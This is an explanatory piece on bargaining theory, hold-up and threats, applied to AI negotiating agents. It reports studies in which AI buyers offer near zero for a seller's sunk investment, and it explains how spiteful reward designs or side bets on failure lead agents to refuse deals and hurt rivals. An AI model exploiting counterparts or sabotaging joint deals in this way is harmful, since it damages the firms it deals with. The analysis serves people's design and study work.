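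### Choosing the threat

In Nash's 1953 model, the parties also choose the fallback. Each first makes a binding threat about what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the fallback payoffs, and the parties then play the demand game.

The table below shows an invented example in which each firm can threaten to walk away or to do something more harmful. Each cell gives the fallback payoffs and, after the arrow, the resulting agreement under Nash's solution.

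| | Firm 2 threatens to go home | Firm 2 threatens to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 threatens to go home | (3, 0) → 6.5 to 3.5 | (1, −1) → 6 to 4 |
| Firm 1 threatens to block the ramp | (1, −4) → 7.5 to 2.5 | (−3, −6) → 6.5 to 3.5 |

Firm 1 does better by threatening to block the ramp, whatever firm 2 threatens, because blocking would hurt firm 2 more than firm 1. By the same reasoning, firm 2 threatens to sue. The firms agree on 6.5 to 3.5, as they would have if both had threatened only to go home. But if the talks break down by accident, the harsher threats leave each firm worse off by 6. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats at something the target does not really value, are one proposal for limiting such losses.

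Nash proved that this game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement. But Binmore and colleagues caution in their survey that his conclusions are meaningful only if the parties have really committed themselves to their threats. Without a binding commitment, firm 1 would not block the ramp once the talks had failed, because it would rather go home whether or not firm 2 sues.

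### Outside options

The other theory starts from haggling. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns making offers, and a deal loses value with each round of delay. Suppose they are dividing 10 units and the loss is 10 percent per round. The party making an offer keeps *x* and offers 10 − *x*. The other could refuse, make the next offer and keep *x* then, which is worth 0.9*x* today. The first offer therefore has to be worth 0.9*x*, so 10 − *x* = 0.9*x* and *x* is about 5.26. As rounds get shorter and the loss per round shrinks, both shares approach 5.

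Suppose firm 1 also has an outside option, a payoff it can take by ending the negotiation for good. If the option is worth 3, firm 1 might threaten to leave unless it gets 6. Firm 2 can ignore this, because staying is worth about 5 to firm 1 and leaving is worth only 3. The split remains 5 to 5. If the option is worth 7, firm 1 would leave rather than accept 5, so firm 2 has to offer 7 and the split is 7 to 3. Firm 2 has no reason to offer more, since 7 is enough to keep firm 1 from leaving.

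This is the outside-option principle, which says that an option to leave sets a minimum on what its owner gets and otherwise has no effect. The table compares the principle with Nash's solution when firm 2's corresponding payoff is zero and both firms are equally patient.

| Firm 1's payoff without a deal | As an outside option | As a fallback payoff in Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 5 | 5 to 5 |
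| 3 | 5 to 5 | 6.5 to 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 to 5 | 7.5 to 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 to 3 | 8.5 to 1.5 |

### Which theory fits which fallback

The two theories are compatible because they concern different ways of failing to agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two models of alternating offers. In one, the parties want to agree because delay makes an agreement worth less to them, and in the other because the talks might break down. As the loss from delay or the risk of breakdown becomes negligible, both models lead to Nash's solution, but the disagreement payoff is different in each.

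The 1989 survey builds on that article and separates three cases. A party may walk out, an outside event may end the talks, or the talks may drag on without a deal. If a party walks out, the outside-option principle applies. In the other two cases, Nash's formula uses what each side receives.

When outside events can end the talks, the fallback payoffs fully affect the agreement because each refusal exposes both parties to the fallback, whether or not either would choose it. Suppose that each refusal carries a 10 percent chance that the talks will end with payoffs (3,0), and that delay does not otherwise reduce payoffs. Firm 1 then gets about 6.7 if it makes the first offer and about 6.3 if firm 2 does. Both figures approach 6.5 as the chance of breakdown approaches zero. Firm 1 gets the larger share without making a threat because its fallback payoff is higher.

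When delay and breakdown both matter, the disagreement payoff lies somewhere in between. If breakdown arrives at rate λ and party *i* discounts the future at rate ρᵢ, the survey puts it at

λbᵢ / (λ + ρᵢ),

where bᵢ is the payoff after a breakdown and the payoff from endless talks is zero. If the two rates are equal, a breakdown payoff of 3 counts as 1.5, and the agreement is 5.75 to 4.25.

In the third case, the fallback lasts while the parties are still negotiating. In a wage dispute, for example, the relevant payoffs are what the workers and the firm receive during the strike, not what they could earn by leaving each other. A machine equivalent might be two delivery robots that stay stopped while their programs negotiate over who goes first. If one robot's owner collects compensation for every minute of the stop, that income improves the terms the owner can get, even if it is too small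 to make the stop attractive.

A dock slot that closes permanently when either program refuses is an example of the first case. With fallback (5,2), agent 1's minimum is 5, which rules out plan B and leaves only plan A, worth 6 to agent 1. If the firms were equally patient and could divide the 10 freely, they would each get about 5 with the same minimum. Some of agent 1's leverage therefore comes from the lack of any plan between A and B. A designer could reduce that leverage by adding intermediate plans to the approved set, without changing the fallback.

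Small changes in the rules can matter just as much. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Avner Shaked studied a variant in which a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, which lets it present any offer as final. The other side believes this in some of the equilibria Shaked found, but not in all of them. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) tested both versions in the laboratory. In theory, first proposers should get significantly more when they can leave after their offer is rejected. The results fitted this prediction once Sloof allowed for a significant fraction of participants who disliked unequal outcomes. The right to trigger a fallback immediately after a rejection may therefore be worth more than the same right one step later.

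### How people bargain

Economists often used to put outside options directly into Nash's formula. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) had people bargain to test whether that method or the outside-option principle predicted better. The two methods differ whenever a party has a valuable option. If the surplus is 10 and one party has an option worth 3, the first method predicts that this party will get 6.5, while the outside-option principle predicts 5. The outside-option principle performed well by comparison.

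A later experiment, Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that the talks would end, and who moved first, in combination. The data largely refuted the theoretical predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. People without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and people with one seemed to expect this. Still, the larger the difference theory predicted between two versions of the game, the more behaviour tended to differ.

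In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn their disagreement payoffs. In about a quarter of cases, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half the total, so an even split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Participants responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. People may therefore not use all their leverage, and it is an open question whether a program trained to maximize its payoff would do the same.

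### When the fallback also hurts the threatener

Most fallbacks are bad for everyone, and there is a simple argument that nobody can use such a fallback as a threat. When it is time to carry out the threat, the threatener has to choose between a poor deal and a worse fallback, so it takes the deal. The other side can predict this and ignore the threat.

With fallback (5,2), a designer can make agent 1's threat to refuse plan B empty by charging a fee of just over 1 for refusing, even though agent 1 would never have paid it. Such a fee could therefore change which plan the programs choose, even if the designer sees no refusals.

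Economists have given four replies to this argument, each describing a way for an agent to gain from a fallback it does not want.

An agent can commit to a threat by removing its own ability to give in. Suppose the fallback is (3,0) and firm 1 installs a program that can only accept plan A. If firm 2 knows this, its best response is to accept A. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, doubted that people can often make commitments like this. Software might make them easier, but firm 1 would still have to convince firm 2 that nobody can replace the program during the talks.

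Firm 2 can also install a stubborn program. If both firms do so, the slot closes, and firm 1 gets 3 and firm 2 gets 0. Suppose each firm decides without seeing the other's choice, and the two plans are equally likely if neither commits. In one equilibrium, firm 1 commits a fifth of the time and firm 2 half the time, so the slot closes one time in ten. Firm 1 then expects 4.5 and firm 2 expects 4.8, whereas both would expect 5 if neither could commit. Vincent Crawford's 1982 model lets a party back down from a commitment by accepting a penalty, but the party does not know the size of the penalty when it makes its demand. According to the 1989 survey, he found that deadlock can still happen and that raising the penalty does not necessarily make it rarer.

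**Reputation.** Agent 1 loses only 1 by refusing plan B under (3,0), and gains 2 if a later counterpart hears of the refusal and names A instead of B. With one later meeting, agent 1 gains on average if the refusal raises the chance of this by more than 50 percentage points. With ten such meetings, an increase of more than 5 percentage points in each is enough. But if everyone knows which meeting is the last and that agent 1 cares only about its payoff, the threat is empty in that meeting, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

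Reputation can still matter despite this reasoning if counterparts think agent 1 might be truly obstinate, because a flexible agent can then gain by imitating an obstinate one. Some people in bargaining experiments do make counteroffers that are worse for them than the offer they just rejected. Many copies of one AI model may be negotiating at once, so a single refusal could affect what counterparts expect from all of them.

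In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described the "threat that leaves something to chance". An agent that would never choose the fallback outright may still be willing to create some risk of it. For example, if neither program can predict a deadline exactly, agent 1 could keep rejecting plan B as the deadline approaches. This tactic is known as brinkmanship.

The fallback payoffs determine how much risk each side can stand. Suppose the fallback is (3,0) and each agent can either concede, which gives it 4, or hold out for 6. If *r* is the chance that holding out ends in the fallback, agent 1 is willing to hold out as long as

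6(1 − r) + 3r > 4,

that is, up to a risk of two in three. Agent 2 gets nothing from the fallback, so its condition is 6(1 − *r*) > 4 and its limit is one in three. If the risk is rising and both agents know these limits, agent 2 has reason to concede first. Nash's formula also favours plan A, since the product of the gains is 3 × 4 = 12 under A and 1 × 6 = 6 under B. A fallback of (3,0) is therefore too weak to support a flat refusal, but it can still help agent 1.

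**Conflict during the talks.** The parties can also choose how to act while they disagree. *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1991) models a union and a firm negotiating a new wage. Whenever they fail to agree, the union decides whether to strike or keep working at the old wage. Striking costs the union money, so a threat to strike even once looks empty. But the union may expect that if it doesn't strike when it should, the firm will treat it as weak and the wage will stay low from then on. Striking is then the better choice, which makes the threat credible. In some equilibria, strikes occur before a deal even though both sides are fully informed from the start.

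Busch and Wen generalized this idea in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), in which the parties play a game after each rejected offer, and that game can be of any kind. Such models can have many equilibria, some with immediate agreement and some with long delays. They show that threats can be credible even when carrying them out would hurt the party making them, but they lack the single prediction that made Rubinstein's model attractive.

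All four replies require more than a single refusal between agents that know each other's payoffs. A designer can therefore check whether the agents can bind themselves, meet repeatedly, create risk or hurt each other while they negotiate. If none of these is possible, the simple argument holds, and an agent gains no leverage by threatening to trigger a fallback that would hurt it.

### Language models as negotiators

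To use the fallback as leverage, a language model would need to refuse deals that are worse than the fallback, work out what the other side wants, and use that knowledge to get better terms. The three experiments described here, all published in 2026, measured these skills but were not designed to test whether models make threats or carry them out.

Weaker models often fail to refuse deals that lose money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not, over a quantity and a payment. The models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, but in the least capable tier, 19.2 percent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one party, compared with 0.6 percent in the middle tier and none in the most capable. A counterpart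 could therefore push an agent that accepts losses below what it would have received from no deal.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested refusal more directly in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. They had 13 AI agents each negotiate a price with a scripted counterpart in 1,800 episodes. In some episodes no price suited both sides, and the right move was to leave. One of the six types of counterpart bargained hard and used pressuring language, so the benchmark tests how agents cope with pressure but not whether they apply it. The leading models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gain they captured. Failing to reach a deal was worth zero to both sides in every episode, so the results cannot show whether an agent with a better fallback would demand more.

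In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models found it easier to identify what the other side wanted than to use that knowledge. Copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. The researchers gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked summary of the other's preferences, and ran 100 trials of each version. They also read the models' written reasoning. Informed buyers had correctly identified most of the seller's main priorities by the middle of the talks, while informed sellers took longer to identify the buyer's.

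The information did not reliably help the side that had it. Telling only the seller about the buyer lowered the seller's average result from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is an agent's walk-away value and 1 is its ideal contract. Sellers mostly used what they knew to accommodate the buyer, without getting much in return. The final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than how much either side cared about price. In a second experiment, before each offer, agents had to state what they would give and what they wanted in return. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 percent.

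Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1, but both models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better. The design also left little room for threats because it set each agent's walk-away value at that of its worst feasible contract, so refusing could hardly ever leave an agent better off. Models that fail to use their knowledge in this setting might still use a good fallback if they had one. *NegotiationArena*, a set of negotiation games that Bianchi and others published in 2024, is more relevant to threats. Cosentino and colleagues report that it showed that tactics such as aggression can change the final payoffs.

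Patience was the only source of bargaining power that clearly worked. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the discount factors in the prompts explained 90 percent of the variation that the design factors produced in how the parties divided the gains. A company can therefore tell its agent to bargain as if delay mattered little, even when delay hurts it. This resembles a commitment, because the agent will hold out longer than the company would. But both sides knew the discount factors from their prompts, so the experiment does not show whether a counterpart would believe a company that only claimed to be patient.

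## Hold-up: threats after an investment has been made

Bargaining power can shift during a relationship when one side spends money that it cannot get back. Suppose a supplier adapts a machine to one customer's factory, and the adaptation is useless to anyone else. Economists call this a relationship-specific investment. Once the supplier has paid for it, the customer can offer a very low price, and the supplier will accept because no sale would be even worse. Extracting better terms in this way is called hold-up. A supplier that expects it may not invest, and then both firms miss out on the gains.

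### The game without a contract

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, studied a small version of this problem in the laboratory. A seller has one unit and only one possible buyer. The unit is worth 10 to the buyer as it stands and 22 if the seller first adapts it. Adapting it costs the seller 8, so the net gain is 4. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but a court could not verify it, so the parties cannot write a contract that pays for adaptation directly.

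Without a contract, the seller decides whether to adapt, the buyer then names a price, and the seller accepts or rejects it. If the seller rejects it, the fallback is no trade. Backward induction starts from the seller's choice to accept or reject.

1. *The seller's answer.* A seller that has adapted gets the price minus 8 if it accepts and −8 if it rejects. The 8 is gone either way, so any price above zero is better than no trade. The same is true of a seller that has not adapted.
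2. *The buyer's offer.* The buyer expects this and offers 0, or 1 if it thinks the seller would turn down 0. It offers no more for an adapted unit than for an unadapted one.
3. *The investment.* Adapting would leave the seller with −8 or −7. Not adapting leaves it with 0 or 1, so it does not adapt.

Both sides would have done better if the seller had adapted and the buyer had paid 10, with the seller making 2 and the buyer 12. But the buyer cannot credibly promise to pay 10, because once the seller has adapted, the buyer does better by offering 1.

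Hold-up can also occur when the buyer has less power. Suppose the seller gets a fraction *s* of the unit's value to the buyer. Adapting then raises the seller's revenue by 12*s* and costs 8, so it is profitable only if *s* is more than two thirds. With an even split, adapting raises the price from 5 to 11, and the extra 6 does not cover the cost.

### Final and renegotiable options

Now suppose the parties sign an option contract, which lets the buyer purchase the unit for 15 after seeing whether the seller has adapted it. If the buyer declines, no sale can ever take place.

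The buyer can trigger the fallback unilaterally by declining the unit, but it would do so only if the seller had not adapted it. Buying an adapted unit gives the buyer 22 − 15 = 7, buying an unadapted one loses it 5, and declining gives it nothing. The seller therefore adapts, because doing so earns it 15 − 8 = 7 and not adapting earns it nothing.

This protection disappears if the buyer can let the option lapse and then make a new offer. The parties are then back in the game without a contract, where the seller accepts 1 even for an adapted unit. Declining the option now gives the buyer 21 instead of nothing, while exercising it gives 7. The seller expects this and does not adapt. The fallback is still no trade, which neither side wants, but the buyer's refusal no longer leads directly to it.

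A contract that makes the sale automatic at a fixed price of 15 also fails. The seller gets 15 whether or not it adapts, so it does not adapt and saves the 8. The buyer would then pay 15 for a unit worth 10, so it refuses to sign.

Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, showed that it matters a great deal whether an investment is "selfish", meaning it benefits the investor, or "cooperative", meaning it benefits the other side. A fixed price can protect a selfish investment. For example, suppose the unit is always worth 22 to the buyer, and the seller can spend 8 to cut its production cost from 12 to zero. At a fixed price of 15, the seller earns 7 if it invests and 3 if it doesn't, because it keeps the whole saving.

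Adapting the unit for the buyer is a cooperative investment. Che and Hausch found that, for this kind of investment, a contract leaves the parties no better off than bargaining afterwards without one if they cannot commit not to renegotiate. According to Itoh and Morita (2006), in *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem*, this holds for every division of bargaining power when the investments are purely cooperative. A seller that expects more than two thirds of the value will still adapt the unit, but it would have done so without a contract.

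### The same game with people and with AI agents

Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment had 960 participants, and each pair played once. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play four of the versions from that experiment. They added a fifth in which the rules include 15 as a common but non-binding price.

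The agents were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent's prompt contained the name of the firm it acted for, an instruction to maximize that firm's profit, and the full rules. The researchers wrote 96 business scenarios, such as an aquarium buying a seawater treatment unit. Half used the original numbers, in thousands of dollars, and half used triple those amounts. Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol sold to Sol, for 1,440 games in all.

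| Terms | Theory predicts investment | Pairs of people in which the seller invested | Pairs of AI agents in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | no | 41.5% (22 of 53) | 0 of 288 |
| Reference price of 15 | no | not tested | 0 of 288 |
| Fixed price of 15 | no | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 0 of 288 |
| Final option at 15 | yes | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 288 of 288 |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | no | 67.2% (43 of 64) | 0 of 288 |

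Many people invested where theory predicts they would not, and the renegotiable option raised the investment rate from 41.5 to 67.2 percent. Fairness alone does not easily explain the increase, because the buyer is free to set the price after the investment in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract acts as a reference point. A buyer whose signed contract mentions 15 may feel that offering 1 is indecent, and the seller may count on that. *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) provides separate evidence from human buyers and sellers that an initial contract affects renegotiation.

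The agents showed no such effect. One Opus seller with a renegotiable option explained that the buyer would gain more by declining the option and offering about 0, and concluded: "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." Every game with a reference price, a renegotiable option or no contract ended in the sale of an unadapted unit, and all but two of the 864 offers were 0 or 1. Each game therefore missed the gain of 4 that adapting would have created.

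The fixed-price games did end in the fallback. All 288 buyers refused to sign, because they would get 0 without a deal and expected to lose 5 on the sale. This is strategic triggering by buyers who preferred the fallback to the deal. In a follow-up experiment that supports this reading, Yao and colleagues set the fixed price below the value of an unadapted unit, and every buyer signed.

### What a buyer would pay after the investment

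No seller adapted without the protection of a final option, so the main games could not show how buyers would treat a seller that did. Yao and colleagues therefore tested buyers separately in 768 cases with either no contract or a renegotiable option, giving each buyer the usual instructions and telling it whether the seller had adapted.

Every buyer offered 0 or 1, even for an adapted unit worth 22, or 66 in the scenarios with tripled numbers. No buyer with a renegotiable option exercised it. If sellers had accepted these offers, adapting would have left them 7.8 to 8.0 worse off on average, nearly the full cost of adapting. The sellers in the main games had predicted this well. When there was no final option, they expected adapting to raise their revenue by at most 0.29 on average.

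This is the study's only direct evidence of exploitation, and it involved no live seller, who might have rejected an offer of 1 out of something like resentment. Such a rejection seems unlikely for these two models, because their sellers accepted the very low offers for unadapted units in all 864 games.

### Calculation or recall

Economics textbooks cover the hold-up problem, so a model could have given the right answers from memory. In the original game, a seller could also have chosen correctly by following a crude rule, such as "adapt if the option price is more than the cost".

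Yao and colleagues tested this with 384 games that used new numbers, which reversed the right answer in half of the games. In one scenario, adapting costs the seller 8 and raises the unit's value from 14 to 42, and the option price is 10. A seller following the crude rule would adapt and end up 8 worse off, because the buyer will pay 10 even if the unit is worth only 14. None of the 48 sellers in games of this type adapted.

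In another scenario, the unadapted unit is worth 17, the option price is 21 and adapting costs 30. By adapting, the seller would make the sale but lose 9. This scenario can identify a seller that adapts whenever the buyer would otherwise decline, but there is much less evidence from it. A contract on these terms is worth nothing to either side, and Sol never signed one as a seller. Only nine games reached the point where the seller chooses whether to adapt. Opus was the seller in all nine and never adapted.

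The most important result is also the hardest to test by changing the numbers. With a renegotiable option, the right choice is never to adapt, whatever the option price, so a seller that calculates would choose the same as one that recalls that such options fail. The sellers' written reasons and the buyers' low offers suggest calculation, but how the models reach their choices remains open.

The textbook behaviour did not depend on the instruction to maximize profit. In another 1,152 games, the researchers removed that instruction from half of the prompts and stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding. Every seller still adapted with a final option, and none did with a renegotiable option or no contract. These games are weaker evidence about agents with other aims, because the prompts still cast each model as a firm's sales or procurement agent, and one of the two wordings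 still described the payoffs as profit.

### How far the result reaches

The study is a preprint from October 2026, and its results come from two models. Sol took part in every game between two agents, so Opus never played against itself. The scenarios in the main study all describe the same game, so the score of 288 out of 288 shows that the behaviour is consistent across descriptions, but it doesn't show that the behaviour would carry over to other kinds of negotiation.

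The setting also favoured hold-up, because the agents met once, knew every payoff and could not exchange messages. Yao and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Ellingsen and Johannesson, which found that promises and threats both reduce hold-up among people. A firm's purchasing agent, by contrast, would rarely know exactly what a supplier had spent, and it might need the same supplier next year. The comparison with people is also loose, because Hoppe and Schmitz's participants used a different interface and played for their own money.

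Still, this is direct evidence about AI agents, and it concerns a protection that worked fairly well between people. If a company moved its purchasing from staff to software and kept the same renegotiable contracts, its suppliers could invest less.

### Making the terms final

Yao and colleagues recommend an option that excludes renegotiation. The option price must be higher than both the cost of adapting and the value of the unadapted unit, and lower than the value of the adapted one. In the original game, that range is 10 to 22. A designer therefore needs a rough idea of all three figures.

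Enforcing the exclusion is harder because, if the buyer lets the option lapse on an adapted unit, both sides would gain from a new deal and so have a reason to get around the rule. A trading platform can refuse to process a second contract, but it may not be able to stop the two firms from trading elsewhere. If the seller expects such a deal, the option gives it no protection.

When the rule does hold, it can be wasteful. If the buyer's program crashes before it exercises the option, the firms lose the sale even though the unit is worth 22 to the buyer. If demand falls and the adapted unit is worth only 14, the buyer declines to pay 15 and the unit goes to waste.

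### Keeping the option open during the talks

Some economists argue that renegotiation doesn't have to defeat an option. In the agents' game, the buyer lost the option by declining it and made its new offer afterwards. Suppose instead that the buyer offers 1 for an adapted unit while the option is still open. The seller can safely refuse, because it knows the buyer would then rather pay 15 for a unit worth 22 than go without.

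In *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, Watson and Wignall (2010) analyse a model in which an unadapted unit is worthless and the parties can renegotiate before they trade. They prove that an option can always produce efficient investment if the buyer completes the trade, for example by installing the product. If the seller completes it by delivering, the result depends on bargaining power, and efficient investment is impossible when the seller's share of the value is less than its cost. Models like Che and Hausch's omit this distinction because an outside enforcer carries out the trade, so the buyer's own decision cannot serve as an option.

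If the buyer can buy on any day, it might respond by declining every day in the hope that the seller will lower the price. Watson and Wignall find that an open-ended option at a constant price can have two equilibria, one in which the option protects the seller and one in which the parties in effect bargain from scratch. A contract whose terms change over time can remove the second equilibrium.

Evans (2008), in *Simple efficient contracts in complex environments*, reaches a similar result in a setting that includes Che and Hausch's. One party sets the terms of trade, and the other has a non-expiring option to accept them. An efficient equilibrium generally exists, but so do others, and the parties have to settle on the right one. Lyon and Rasmusen (2004), in *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored*, also defend buyers' options, arguing that earlier work incorrectly modelled the buyer's threats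 to act inefficiently.

The practical difference for a designer is that the investor has some protection if a failed renegotiation returns the agents to the original terms, but none if it leads to no trade. Yao and colleagues tested only the no-trade version, so their result does not cover every contract that allows renegotiation.

### Changing what each side gets without a deal

An investment is harder to exploit if it keeps some value elsewhere. If another customer would pay 9 for the adapted unit and nothing for the unadapted one, the buyer has to offer at least 9, so the seller makes at least 1 by adapting. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, by Edlin and Hermalin, shows that options achieve the best outcome when this improvement in the investor's bargaining position outweighs the hold-up effect. But the most useful adaptations may be ones that nobody else wants. Damages can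 also raise the investor's payoff when a deal fails. *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments*, by Che and Chung (1999), finds that reimbursing the investor's spending works best.

A better alternative for the buyer can even protect the seller. Suppose the two sides would split the value evenly, but the buyer has an outside option worth 12. If the seller adapts, the buyer must get 12 of the 22 to stay, which leaves the seller 10, or 2 after its costs. If the seller doesn't adapt, the unit is worth only 10, so the buyer leaves and the seller gets nothing. The seller therefore adapts, which it would not have done without the buyer's outside option. In a laboratory test by Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek that Yao and colleagues cite, investment stayed below the efficient level even when the buyer's alternative was good enough to set the price.

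### Letting the investor set the price

An investor that can make the final offer keeps the value it creates. Yao and colleagues tested this in a separate study in which the AI agent was a buyer that could invest and the seller was a simple pricing program. In one scenario, a film studio can prepare its soundstage for a supplier's equipment at levels 0, 1, 2 or 3, which make the supplier's service worth 80, 145, 167.5 or 172.5 to the studio, respectively. Each additional level costs 15.

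If the program sets the price, it asks for 0.5 less than the full value, so the studio should not invest. If the studio sets the price, it can pay 0.5 and should choose level 2, which leaves it with 167.5 − 30 − 0.5 = 137. As the studio, Opus and Sol made the best investment choice in all 768 of their decisions.

Two smaller models gained much less than they could have from setting the price, largely because they misjudged how the program would react. The best choices would have earned 137 on average across the scenarios. GPT-5.6 Luna earned 88.9 less than that, mostly because it offered far more than the program required, and Claude Haiku 5.5 earned 31.8 less. Telling them exactly how the program would react reduced these shortfalls to 37.2 and 5.1.

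This remedy also works best when only one side invests. If the seller in the original game could name the price, it would ask for about 22, and the buyer would get almost nothing. The hold-up problem would then shift from the seller to any buyer that first had to spend 3 on preparing its site. Such a buyer would lose money by taking part, so it would stay out.

### Repeated dealing

A buyer that needs the same seller again has a reason to pay fairly. Suppose it promises 9 for each adapted unit, which leaves it 13 per round. If it breaks its promise and pays nothing, it gets 22 once. The seller then stops adapting, and in each later round the buyer gets an unadapted unit, worth 10, for almost nothing. Breaking the promise therefore gains the buyer 9 now and costs it 3 in every later round, so it keeps its promise if it expects at least three more rounds on average.

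Itoh and Morita show that a formal contract can help or hurt such an arrangement. Suppose adapting a unit costs the seller 8, and another customer would pay 4 for an unadapted unit but nothing for an adapted one. A buyer that broke its promise would have to pay only what the other customer would. By adapting, the seller spends 8 and gives up 4, so the buyer's promise has to be worth 12. A fixed-price contract guarantees the same basic price for both units, so the promise has to cover only the 8. But if adapting raised the unit's value to the other customer by 4, the seller would recover 4 of the 8 without a contract, and the promise would have to cover only the remaining 4. A fixed price would remove that gain and raise the necessary promise to 8, which would give the buyer more reason to break it.

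Repeated dealing also depends on the seller recognizing the buyer. A company that can relaunch its purchasing agent under a new name could cheat one seller after another and lose little. Yao and colleagues say renegotiable contracts could work better in repeated relationships, but their agents met only once.

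## Using the fallback to hurt a rival

When closing the loading slot gives payoffs of (3,0), a program that maximizes only its own firm's payoff has no reason to close it, but firm 1's program may do so if firm 1 values firm 2's loss. A program that maximizes firm 1's lead is an extreme case, because it weights each unit firm 2 loses as much as a unit firm 1 gains, while most rivals give the other's loss less weight.

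To allow for degrees of rivalry, let agent 1 subtract *w* times firm 2's payoff from its own.

| Outcome | Value to agent 1 | If *w* = 0.5 | If *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (6,4) | 6 − 4*w* | 4 | 2 |
| Plan B (4,6) | 4 − 6*w* | 1 | −2 |
| Fallback (3,0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Agent 1 prefers the closed slot to plan A when 3 > 6 − 4*w*, or when the weight *w* is above 0.75. It prefers the closed slot to plan B when 3 > 4 − 6*w*, or when *w* is above one sixth. Each threshold is what agent 1 gives up by closing the slot, divided by what agent 2 loses. Agent 1 gives up only 1 by refusing plan B, while agent 2 loses 6, so a slight rivalry is enough to make agent 1 refuse. A fee for refusing raises both thresholds, to 1.25 and 0.5 if the fee is 2.

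A weight between one sixth and 0.75 gives agent 1 leverage. Its threat to refuse plan B, which isn't credible without any rivalry, becomes credible at a weight of 0.5, and if agent 2 knows this, it names plan A. A firm that cares only about profit could therefore gain by building a moderately spiteful program and letting its rival find out. Above 0.75 the tactic backfires, because the program refuses plan A as well.

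Common ways of rewarding agents create such a weight, though few designers would write one into a program on purpose. Suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff minus the average payoff of its competitors. With one competitor, the weight is 1. In a group of five agents, the weight on each competitor is one quarter, and agent 1 still refuses plan B. In a group of eight, the weight is one seventh, and agent 1 accepts both plans.

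Rewards for market share have a similar effect. If agent 1 is scored on its share of the two firms' combined earnings, it gets 60 percent under plan A, 40 percent under plan B and 100 percent if the slot closes.

In a tournament, the weight depends on the standings. Suppose the firm with the higher earnings at the end of the month wins a prize of 10, and firm 1 is 2.5 behind with one slot left. Plan A would leave it 0.5 behind. Closing the slot would put it 0.5 ahead, so agent 1 gives up 3 in earnings to win 10. If firm 1 were 10 ahead or 10 behind, it would take plan A. A designer who tested the programs in the middle of the month might miss the problem.

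### Bets on failure

An agent can also want a joint project to fail because it has a side interest that pays out on failure. Suppose firm 1 buys an insurance policy that pays 4 if the slot closes. Once it has paid the premium, the closed slot is worth 3 + 4 = 7 to firm 1, so its program refuses both plans even though firm 1 bears firm 2 no ill will. The dock contract would not reveal the policy.

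The best-documented human cases involve credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer of protection pays regular premiums. If the company defaults, the seller pays the buyer the difference between the face value of the debt and its market price. For example, if the debt is trading at 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays $600 on $1,000 of protection. The buyer doesn't have to own any of the debt.

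A lender that buys more credit default swap protection than it needs can profit from its borrower's default. Hu (2018), in *Corporate Distress, Credit Default Swaps, and Defaults*, gives the example of a creditor that has lent a company $50 million and holds $200 million of protection. If the debt fell to 40 cents on the dollar in a default, this creditor would lose $30 million on the loan and collect $120 million on the swaps. It keeps all of a lender's rights, including the right to refuse a rescue. Hu also points out that outsiders generally cannot see such positions. A central database records nearly all swaps, but its subscribers see only totals for each company, not what any one fund holds.

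### Hovnanian's planned default

Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, needed to refinance its debt in 2017 and at first struggled to find lenders. GSO Capital Partners, an affiliate of the investment company Blackstone, offered it unusually cheap financing on the condition that it default on a small payment. The findings of fact in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) describe how the plan was meant to work.

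1. GSO bought a large amount of protection against a Hovnanian default.
2. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's own notes, which paid 8 percent interest.
3. Hovnanian would skip the $1.04 million in interest due to that subsidiary on 1 May 2018, although it had the money. A missed payment triggers the swaps only if it is at least $1 million.
4. Hovnanian would also issue new notes that paid only 5 percent and ran until 2040. These would trade well below face value. Because the payout on a swap depends on the company's cheapest debt, they would increase what the sellers owed.

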